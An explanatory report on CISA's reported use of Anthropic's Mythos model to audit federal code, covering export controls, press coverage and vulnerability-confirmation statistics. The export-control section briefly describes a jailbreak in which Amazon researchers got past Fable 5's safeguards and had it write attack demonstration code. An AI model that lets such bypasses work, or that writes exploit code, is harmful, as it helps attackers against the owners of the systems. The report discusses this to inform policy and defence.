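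A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and others. The order allowed 60 days to set up this process, so Mythos Preview probably wasn't a covered model when CISA received it.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Companies would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would stop participants from duplicating or disrupting each other's scans, confirm which flaws were real, and help decide which patches should go out first. The order set the same deadline for improving the defences of military and national security systems, and for searching for grant money that could support AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

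AI developers could also volunteer their most capable models for government review. The text provides for this review up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports said up to 30 days before public release, which for a model like Mythos would come later. The section on these reviews says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

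The order makes CISA partly responsible for getting models of this kind to agencies, and it would be odd to give CISA that role if it had no such models itself. The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, or require CISA to scan other agencies' code.

### CISA gets the model

Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, published on 11 June, reported that officials were discussing a bigger role for CISA. Three people with knowledge of the talks said CISA might coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies. One of them, a White House official, said CISA was not yet using the model but that access was "imminent".

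The plan was for CISA to scan agencies' networks for public-facing vulnerabilities and other security flaws. This sounds closer to CISA's usual external testing than to the audit of code repositories that Satter later reported. The plan may have changed, or the sources may have been describing different parts of it.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cautioned reporters on 10 June that using AI would involve "a training curve" and would not solve all of an organisation's problems with old technology and unpatched flaws. CISA issued its directive on ranking security fixes the same day.

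On 17 June, Defense One reported that CISA had full access to Mythos Preview, citing a US official and a second person, both unnamed. The US official said CISA had gained access about a week earlier, which would be around 10 June, though the White House official's remark suggests it could have been a day or two later. CISA did not respond to Defense One's request for comment.

The official added that the Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Defense One did not report what was missing. Presumably CISA would have wanted to know whose systems it could scan, whether it needed the agencies' agreement, and who could see the results, since a list of unfixed flaws in government software would be very useful to a foreign spy. Satter's July story mentions no such guidance, so it is unclear whether the White House supplied it before the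 scanning began.

The executive order may have prompted the access, since the two came about eight days apart. Both could also have resulted from the discussions about CISA's role, which had been going on for weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the government for ten weeks as it developed the order's approach. It names the cyber director's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, among others, but not CISA.

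### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American organisations.

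Mythos Preview stayed available. Anthropic said the directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Defense One made the same distinction when it reported CISA's access five days later. CISA could therefore use the older Mythos model during a government ban on the newer one. Headlines about a ban on "Mythos" made this look like a contradiction because they didn't distinguish between the two models.

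#### Why Commerce acted

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of their report and feared that hostile users could do the same.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking ability. Anthropic said the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

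Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also noted that the abilities described in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls, saying in a letter that Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". On this evidence, Anthropic seems to have the stronger technical argument.

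According to Anthropic, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. That is also awkward for a government that wanted AI to defend its systems, because defenders make the same request. This overlap is one reason an agency like CISA would want Mythos rather than Fable.

#### The legal basis and the end of the controls

Commerce relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

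Mayer Brown considered this use of the powers new in several ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its underlying code or data, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without giving them the software, was not an export. It was also using a rule about particular countries' spies to require a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government had not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

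Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June, allowing certain trusted partners access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but did not say whether CISA was one of them. Commerce lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

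Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and help with the new clearinghouse.

### Senator Warner's remark about classified systems

On 11 June, around the time CISA got Mythos Preview, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release.

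The Economist quoted Warner's remark on 14 June, and about a week later social media users turned it into a false claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was talking about an internal test in which government staff reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified networks.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* repeated this inference as fact. It also dated the test to 11 June, which was the date of the hearing, and suggested that the test explained the export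 controls imposed the next day. Anthropic's and CyberScoop's accounts point to the Amazon report instead.

The best account of the test comes from an unnamed US official who spoke to the Associated Press, whose story SecurityWeek carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

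This is a much weaker claim than Warner's. Warner may have simplified what Rudd told him, or Rudd may have been describing results that the official left out. Joshi's correction was about how he had presented the quotation, so it doesn't settle what Rudd said.

The official's version still suggests that Mythos could find flaws in well-protected government systems, which is some evidence that it would be useful to CISA. But the evidence is thin, because the official gave no numbers and did not say how serious the flaws were. The civilian software CISA deals with may also be quite different from those systems.

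### Was the policy inconsistent?

The government's treatment of Anthropic looked erratic from outside. Trump told every agency to drop the company in February, but by April his officials were negotiating to use its new model. The Pentagon called the company a security risk while the NSA used its product. The June executive order stated that it created no licensing requirement for new models, but ten days later Commerce demanded a licence.

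Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. He pointed out that the same Commerce bureau was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

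The administration has answered some of this. The Pentagon objected to depending on Anthropic in military operations, and an official told Axios that a department worried about attacks on the electric grid had no reason to share that objection. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the export controls on itself through "recklessness", because it had not taken the government's concerns about Fable 5 seriously enough. Several sources said the government had warned Anthropic that the release of Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order.

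People close to Anthropic dispute that account. They say that the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The Pentagon's answer is reasonable in CISA's case. A supplier's limits on autonomous weapons have little to do with whether its model can find a bug in a benefits website. It also makes sense to give a vetted agency a powerful model while worrying about a related model that anyone can use. The executive order's commitment not to require licences applied only to its section on frontier models, so Commerce did not break it by using a separate export law.

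But these answers don't explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, even though the jailbreak was of Fable 5. They also don't fully explain the NSA's use of an Anthropic model. The Pentagon could say that testing software with a model is less risky than relying on it in combat. But that would be a reason to keep Anthropic out of certain weapons systems, whereas Hegseth had tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company.

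The charge of inconsistency seems fair overall, though it applies more to how officials made these decisions than to what they were trying to achieve. Agencies' technology chiefs were still describing a "general prohibition" on dealing with Anthropic more than two months after Lin had blocked the president's ban. This may also be why CISA received Mythos later than the NSA. But Axios could not establish why CISA missed the first rollout, and turmoil after the agency's staff cuts may also have slowed it down.

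## What was reported about the scanning in July 2026

Less than four weeks after CISA received Mythos Preview, Reuters reported that the agency was using Mythos to search government code and had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Almost everything the public knows about the scanning comes from this one short article.

### The Reuters story, claim by claim

Reuters published Satter's exclusive, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, on Monday, 6 July 2026. Satter attributed three claims about the scanning to unnamed sources and listed some things Reuters had tried and failed to find out.

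| What Satter reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| CISA is using Mythos to scan government code repositories for flaws that spies or criminals could use | Three sources |
| The Attack Surface Evaluation team is doing the scanning | One source |
| The audits have already uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities | Two sources |
| How much code the team has gone through | Reuters could not establish this |
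| The nature and severity of the flaws | Reuters could not establish this |

The claim that CISA is scanning repositories has the best support. Satter described the three people only as familiar with the matter, so readers can't tell whether they work at CISA, or whether two of them heard it from the third. But their account fits what sources told other reporters in June, when Washington Technology reported a plan for CISA to run Mythos scans and Defense One reported that CISA had the model. Those stories make it likely that CISA was using Mythos for something, but they are weaker support for the claim about repositories, because the June plan was to scan agencies' networks. The trade-press stories that followed in July all relied on Reuters for the claim about repositories.

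Only one source named the team, but the claim is plausible because the team already tests other agencies' security. If the source is right, the people reviewing Mythos's findings have experience breaking into systems. That should help them judge which flaws an attacker could exploit, although it doesn't make them experts in how a particular agency's software is supposed to work.

The claim of a "large number" of vulnerabilities is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Neither source elaborated. They may have meant only confirmed flaws, or everything Mythos listed, which could include many false positives and duplicates.

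The timing suggests that much of the list was unconfirmed. CISA had had the model for about 26 days when the story appeared. A model can flag thousands of possible vulnerabilities in that time, but people take much longer to check them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its contractors had checked only 198 of the model's thousands of reports. CISA's team might have worked faster, but it was working with other agencies' unfamiliar code.

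It's also unclear by what standard the number was large. For example, two hundred real flaws would be alarming in one small program but unsurprising in fifty million lines of old code.

### How officials and Anthropic responded

A CISA representative told Satter in June that he would check whether there was anything to share, then did not respond to further emails. Anthropic did not respond to questions about the scanning, and the NSA and the White House did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

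The Next Web's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026) reported that both CISA and Anthropic had "declined to describe the work", whereas Satter reported only that they hadn't answered. Two days later, Asokan (2026), in *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*, again reported no immediate response from either organisation about which systems the team had tested or what it had found.

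CISA's silence is weak evidence for the story, because the agency would have had an obvious reason to deny reading other agencies' code if it wasn't doing so. But it had also ignored Defense One's questions in June, and it may have stayed quiet for security reasons or because its supplier was in a public fight with the Pentagon.

The closest thing to an official comment came on 10 June, at about the time CISA got the model. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that "nothing's a magic wand when it comes to vulnerability remediation," according to Washington Technology. He was talking about AI in general and did not mention scanning code.

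News outlets do not seem to have reported any official confirmation or denial by early December 2026. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a long assessment of AI in cyberattack and defence. Its summary says that defenders can use generative AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code, but does not mention CISA's work with Mythos.

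Confirmation could still appear in less visible records, such as written testimony to Congress, purchasing records, or the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. Its absence from any of these would be only weak evidence against the reports. Anthropic gave the first users of Mythos Preview free credits, and if CISA got a similar deal, there may be no contract that names the model. An inventory entry might refer only to AI-assisted code review, and officials could have briefed members of Congress in private.

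### How the story changed in later coverage

Within three days, some outlets were attributing claims to Reuters that Satter had not written. The most persistent error was the word "pilot". Lagonsin's *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws* (2026), published on the trade site SecurityBrief on 8 July, cites Reuters for the claim that the scanning is part of a "pilot programme". Tarre's *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (2026), published there the next day, attributes the same claim to people cited by Reuters.

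The word "pilot" does not appear in the copies of Satter's story on the radio station WDEZ's site and the security site teiss, or in Insurance Journal's copy, Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Another version might have contained it. The word may also have come from CISA's earlier test of AI tools, which CISA called a pilot.

A pilot is normally small and temporary, and ends with an evaluation. The president set a deadline for the 2023–24 test, and a report on it went to the White House. Satter's sources described none of this for the Mythos scanning. It could be a trial or the start of a permanent service, and there may be no final report.

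The SecurityBrief articles also changed Satter's "large number" of vulnerabilities to "multiple" vulnerabilities, which could mean two. Both writers said the flaws were found in testing, whereas Satter had called the work audits. Together, these small changes make the scanning sound more tentative than Satter's sources did.

Tarre also wrote that human security teams "must still validate and remediate issues". This was Tarre's own observation, and it is surely right about AI tools in general, but CISA has not published a procedure for checking what Mythos flags in agencies' code.

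CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities* wrongly described CISA's use of Mythos as coming "despite a standing national security ban". One of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was still in force, but in March Judge Lin had blocked the president's order to civilian agencies. White House officials had also spent part of June discussing how CISA should use the model, so CISA was not defying the White House.

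The Next Web handled the uncertainty better by telling readers that every claim about CISA's use of Mythos rested on anonymous sources, and that there was no public account of which systems CISA had scanned or what happened to the findings. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) also stated that neither CISA nor Anthropic had commented on the record.

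The trade press added opinions from security professionals, none of whom claimed inside knowledge of the scanning. Several warned that Mythos would produce more flags than anyone could use. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was more enthusiastic. He told SecurityBrief that he had seen federal systems running code that had gone a decade without a serious security review, and that a model like Mythos could get through it in "hours instead of months". If such code is common, it would help explain why the team found so much so soon.

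Krell worried about new code. Programmers at agencies and contractors increasingly write software with AI assistants, and he argued that these assistants add flaws to the same repositories as fast as Mythos finds the old ones: "The backlog doesn't shrink. It gets younger." He wanted CISA to set security standards for AI coding tools in federal work. He also made the strong claim, without giving evidence, that these tools produce insecure code more often than secure code. His basic point doesn't depend on that claim, because a one-off audit of a repository that changes every day will go out of date however good the assistants are.

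He also thought CISA should offer the same scanning to the private companies that run power grids and water systems. In his June executive order, Trump had already told CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure get better defensive tools, though he didn't promise them Mythos.

### What remains unknown

Satter did not say which version of Mythos the team was using. The main independent tests covered Mythos Preview, so they are only a rough guide to how a later model would perform for CISA. The export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for much of June, so most of what the team had found by 6 July probably came from Mythos Preview. Anything it has found since could have come from a stronger and cheaper model.

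Nobody has named the agencies whose code CISA has scanned, which makes it hard to judge how many people any flaws could affect. A flaw in a Treasury payment system could affect millions, while a similar flaw at one of the smallest agencies might affect a few dozen. The names would also suggest whether CISA began with the most important systems or with the agencies willing to share their repositories.

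It is also unclear whether the model runs on Anthropic's own servers, an ordinary commercial cloud, or a cloud reserved for government work. If it runs on Anthropic's servers, then agencies' private code and descriptions of its flaws are passing through a company that the Pentagon calls a supply-chain risk. Anthropic monitors its partners for misuse of Mythos, so it might hold records of what the model read. The contract could forbid or limit this, but its terms aren't public.

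In January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting head at the time had uploaded sensitive files to a public version of ChatGPT. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the agency about the report. A vetted arrangement with Anthropic should be much safer, but the episode is a good reason to ask how safe it is.

A related question is who can see the code and the findings. In a letter dated 19 May 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained about a GitHub repository called "Private-CISA", which an employee of the contractor Nightwing reportedly managed. It exposed usernames and passwords for internal CISA systems. An administrator had switched off the GitHub settings meant to stop people publishing secrets by accident, and cloud access keys in the repository stayed valid for 48 hours after CISA learned of the leak. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Andersen for an urgent classified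 briefing, according to Axios' *Senator requests classified briefing on CISA credentials leak* (2026).

That leak didn't involve Mythos, which CISA received about three weeks later. But a leak of Mythos's findings could be worse. CISA can cancel a stolen password in minutes, while a flaw in an old program may take months to fix, and an attacker who had the findings would know about the flaw all that time. The fewer people who can open the findings, the better, and it would help to know whether contractors can.

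The cost is also unknown. Based on what Anthropic spent on FFmpeg and OpenBSD, searching a hundred repositories would cost about $1 million to $2 million. This estimate is crude because repositories vary enormously in size and later models are cheaper. It also leaves out the staff who check the results, who may well cost more than the model. If Anthropic is supplying the model free, it is unclear what will happen when the free usage runs out.

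The most useful missing figure is the number of confirmed flaws. To judge the project, an outsider would also want to know how many flags the model raised, how many of the confirmed flaws were serious, and how many of them the agencies' older scanners had missed. Without that last figure, it's hard to tell how much Mythos contributed, since some of the code may never have had a proper review with any tool. Even with all these figures, comparisons would be difficult, because GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's defensive abilities.

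Finally, nobody has said who wrote the code, and this has drawn the sharpest public criticism.

### How much should CISA disclose?

Bronwen Aker, an analyst at the security testing company Black Hills Information Security, wanted to know whether Mythos was scanning code written by government staff or software from contractors and vendors. Aker told SecurityBrief that the two are different sorts of problem, and that bugs in a vendor's product used by many agencies threaten the whole supply chain. "The public has a right to know which one this is", Aker said. CPO Magazine ran the same comment, so both reports reflect one person's complaint.

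Aker's distinction is useful because a flaw in a program that only one agency uses puts only that agency's systems at risk, while a single flaw in a commercial product might expose dozens of agencies, as well as companies, hospitals and state governments that bought it. These buyers outside the federal government have a stake in the scanning even though nobody is scanning their systems. Taxpayers might also want to know whether contractors have been delivering unsafe code.

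Aker also described CISA as giving Mythos "the keys" to scan federal code. That overstates the model's access a bit, because a model that reads a program's code can't necessarily do anything to the machines that run it. However, repositories sometimes contain access keys, as CISA discovered in May.

CISA hasn't explained its silence, but there is a strong security argument for part of it. If CISA announced that Mythos had found a serious flaw in the login system of a particular agency's payments website, attackers would know that the flaw existed and where to look for it. Anthropic withheld the details of most of its own findings for this reason.

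AI strengthens the argument. The dispute over whether cheaper models could match Mythos depended largely on whether testers had told the models where to look. A vague public statement about a flaw could help an attacker's model in the same way, and a hint that would once have taken an expert weeks to follow up may now take very little effort. Ensar Seker, the security chief at SOCRadar, told CPO Magazine that the abilities helping defenders find weaknesses were also becoming available to sophisticated attackers.

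But this is an argument for hiding the details of unfixed flaws, and Aker asked only what kind of code CISA was scanning. CISA could answer by breaking down the code by who wrote it, without naming a product or an agency.

CISA could also safely publish the version of Mythos, the work's start date and cost, the kind of cloud the model runs on, and the rules about who may see the findings. An attacker would gain almost nothing from these details. The same is true of totals, such as the number of agencies and lines of code covered, the number of possible flaws Mythos flagged, and the number of flaws people have confirmed and fixed at each level of severity. Similar totals came out in 2023 for CISA's Federal Attack Surface Testing programme.

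Small totals need some care. If CISA had scanned only one vendor's code, anyone who learned that vendor's name could attribute every flaw in the vendor-code count to it. A list of the agencies covered would also show which ones CISA hadn't reached, so publishing the number of agencies would be better than naming them. CISA could hold back the breakdowns until it had scanned enough code to make them anonymous.

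Descriptions of individual flaws should not be made public until the agency has installed the patch. If the flaw is in a commercial product, the vendor's other customers should also have had time to install it. Until then, CISA could give members of Congress the details in a classified briefing, like the one Hassan requested after the password leak.

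## Checking and fixing what the model flags

A flaw that Mythos flags stays in the software until somebody changes the code and installs the new version. CISA has not said how it and the agencies get from a flag to an installed fix, but the steps are fairly standard in the software industry, and Anthropic has published a lot about how they went in Project Glasswing. Reviewers there confirmed most of the serious flags they checked, but repairs were much slower.

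### From a flag to a fix

Reviewers first check whether the flaw is real, usually by running a copy of the program and trying to make it misbehave in the way the model described. On the benefits website, a tester could log in as one invented claimant and try to open another's letter. Reviewers also check whether the flag duplicates an earlier one and whether a newer version of the code already fixes the problem.

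Then they judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. They often can't tell from the repository alone, because it depends on how the agency has set up its network and whether any other part of the program still uses the faulty code, so someone who runs the system has to help. The answer largely determines the fix's priority.

Next, someone has to find the owner of the code, which can be hard for an old application that has passed through several contractors. The owner writes a patch and tests that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Finally, the agency installs the patch on every affected machine, and ideally the people who found the flaw try to trigger it again.

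The table shows who would normally do this work. It describes general practice, and CISA may have arranged things differently for Mythos.

| Kind of code | Confirms the flaw | Judges exploitability and ranks the fix | Writes the patch | Tests and installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by agency staff | Scanning team and agency programmers | Agency | Agency programmers | Agency |
| Written by a contractor | Scanning team and contractor | Agency, with the contractor's help | Contractor, if the contract covers it | Contractor or agency |
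| Commercial product | Vendor | Agency, for its own machines | Vendor | Agency, or the vendor for a cloud service |
| Open-source component | Scanning team, then the maintainers | Agency, for its own systems | Maintainers, or the agency for its own copy | Agency |

If CISA follows this pattern, its team will do much of the confirming but little of the repair. The agencies would be much better off receiving only confirmed flaws than everything Mythos flags, because otherwise their own staff would have to check the flaws as well as fix them.

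### How many flags were real

Anthropic published its first substantial results on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after launch. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security research firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these 6,202, with Anthropic checking only a small number. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

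This confirmation rate is very good for a tool that looks for unknown flaws, but it covers only the flags the model rated serious. The rate for the other 17,000 or so could be lower. All the flags were in open-source code, which the model may have seen in training.

The confirmation rate seems to have held up as checking continued. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had manually reviewed about 6,000. That week, Anthropic said it had verified 5,500 flaws through its open-source scanning, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If both figures describe the same reviews, people were still confirming about nine in ten flags.

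The model's severity ratings look less reliable. In May, about three in ten of the confirmed flaws turned out to be less serious than the model had said. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months after launch. Where the ledger had ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

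Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own software, but they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. At launch, Anthropic's contractors had given flaws the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, but that figure now seems to overstate how accurate the model's ratings are. An agency that relied on them might mark nearly twice as many flaws urgent as it needed to.

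Garrity also questioned Anthropic's confirmation rate, by then 91.4%, because the ledger listed more withdrawn reports (245) than fixed flaws (202). But the withdrawn reports were about 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, roughly what one would expect from a 91% confirmation rate. Most of the other entries were still unresolved, however, so Anthropic might have to withdraw more.

The rate can also vary a lot between projects. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, where Mythos reported five flaws. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. But a sample of five reports carries less weight than one of 1,752.

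Cloudflare had a much better experience. Anthropic reported that the company found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team thought the false positive rate was better than that of human testers.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* also reports few false positives from scans of its open-source projects with Mythos 5. Each scan started from the project's threat model, a description of the attacks the software is supposed to withstand. This let maintainers set aside findings about attacks the project never tried to stop. Agencies could do the same, but someone who understands each application would first have to write its threat model.

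### An illustration of reviewer hours

The following example uses the 90.6% confirmation rate from May and an assumed review time. It is not an estimate for CISA, which has not published its number of flags or how long its staff take to check one.

If a model raises 1,000 flags and a specialist needs an average of four hours to check each one, the checking takes 4,000 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. At the published rate, the specialist confirms 906 flaws and spends 376 hours on the 94 false positives. Including the false positives, checking takes about 4.4 hours per confirmed flaw.

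If only one flag in five were real, as with cURL, the checking would still take 4,000 hours, but it would produce 200 confirmed flaws at 20 hours each. So with a more accurate model, reviewers waste less time on false flags, but they don't necessarily have fewer flags to check. They can save hours by checking faster or by skipping flags that seem minor, but skipping is riskier when the severity ratings are unreliable. Fixing the confirmed flaws takes additional time.

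### How many flaws were fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 and patched 97, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026). They had patched 75 of the 530 flaws in this group rated high or critical.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they conventionally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work, and said some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

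In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, and in May it was too early to expect many patches.

Timing explains less of the later numbers. When Garrity looked, the ledger listed 202 fixes among about 2,500 reports that had reached maintainers, or 8%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, which would be about 17%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. By then, the 90 days had more or less run out for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes and all the withdrawn reports came from that early group, more than two-thirds of the group's reports that weren't withdrawn would still have lacked a fix.

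Organisations seem to fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers. This is encouraging for agencies that still employ the people who wrote their software. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws customers had found but not patched, and companies that buy a tool like this probably have programmers ready to use it.

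The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took less than an hour on average to write a patch, so writing patches may not be the slowest step. People still have to decide whether to trust each patch and fit it into a release with their other changes.

Large vendors have had trouble too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reported that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May about Project Glasswing, as the company raced to fix weaknesses that Mythos had found in its code. ProPublica concluded that Microsoft was struggling to fix them fast enough. Federal agencies use a lot of Microsoft software and can't speed up Microsoft's fixes.

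On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave a newer count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by Glasswing partners between April and July, according to The Hacker News. More than 33,000 of these and the 5,500 open-source flaws had so far been rated high or critical. The partner total comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that extrapolation is hard to check. The total also counts flaws that people had verified, so it gives little indication of how many they had fixed.

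Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a broader security effort. The company wrote that it was "easier than ever to find vulnerabilities" and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Announcing the open-source service the same day, it said the limit was still how many findings people could validate.

The new service, OSS Scanner, shifts the checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the open-source projects themselves. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), projects that opt in receive the model's reports without any human review. Well-staffed projects may prefer this to waiting for Anthropic's reviewers, but a project with one tired volunteer probably shouldn't sign up. The same would be true of agencies if CISA offered them unchecked flags.

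### Alberta's scan

The closest published parallel to CISA's scanning comes from the Canadian province of Alberta. Anthropic published a case study about it on 6 July 2026, the same day as the Reuters story. According to the case study, *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), Alberta's technology ministry scanned 466 million lines of code in about 20 hours. The code came from roughly 1,280 applications and 3,400 repositories, most of which had never had a systematic security review.

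The ministry used Claude Opus and Sonnet models, not Mythos. Anthropic sells these models, so the case study is also an advertisement. The province's announcement, *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, gives the same figures for lines of code and hours.

About 50 AI agents worked in parallel. They first ran a rules engine over each repository to flag known patterns, then reviewed those flags and cited the file and line for each finding so that developers could verify it.

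This is a sensible way to cut false positives, but if the model looks only at what the rules have flagged, it will miss flaws that match no rule, such as the missing permission check on the benefits website. Anthropic said the scan found issues that traditional scanning tools had missed, but did not explain how. Most of the 466 million lines probably got only the quick first pass, so the scan's speed is a poor guide to how long a Mythos audit of the same code would take.

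Alberta's team estimated that this kind of review could otherwise have taken about 6.5 years. That works out to about 72 million lines a year, so the team must have assumed either a very large group of reviewers or people using ordinary scanners. Without knowing which, it is hard to say how much labour the province saved.

BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* says that a human-led review could have cost more than $2 billion. However, Asokan (2026), in *Canadian Province Deploys Claude To Scan 400 Million+ Lines Of Code*, gives about C$2 billion as the cost of modernising the province's technology in the traditional way. That seems more likely, given the size of the figure.

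Asokan made a more serious mix-up about the results on 9 July, writing in an article mainly about CISA that Alberta's scan had identified "185 vulnerable systems". The 185 are ageing applications that one ministry uses and Alberta plans to replace with 16 modern ones. Asokan had described them correctly two days earlier. Neither Anthropic's case study nor the province's announcement gives the number of vulnerable systems, the number of flaws, or the share of flags that turned out to be false.

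Alberta is more useful as an example of how to organise repairs. Claude could often write a fix and test it. If a program had no automated tests, Claude wrote those first. It also rebuilt some programs that were too old or complicated to patch efficiently, taking as little as four or five days. The ministry's engineers reviewed and approved every patch before it went into use.

But this ministry maintains the systems of all 27 provincial ministries, so the people who ran the scan could also change the code. CISA would have to persuade or order dozens of separate agencies to change their code.

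### Warnings about noise and backlogs

In July, several security professionals told SecurityBrief that finding flaws in federal code would be the easy part. Chris Traynor, a penetration tester at Black Hills Information Security, expected AI scanning to produce "a lot of unactionable output very quickly", Tarre reported. Traynor worried less about the model inventing flaws than about it reporting real ones that are hard to exploit. Most real flaws can be exploited only under very specific conditions, and Traynor thought the complicated ones that AI finds might be even harder.

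In the Glasswing results, about nine in ten of the flaws flagged as serious were real. But when maintainers rated the severity of flaws, they considered only about half serious, so many of the confirmed flaws could be fixed later.

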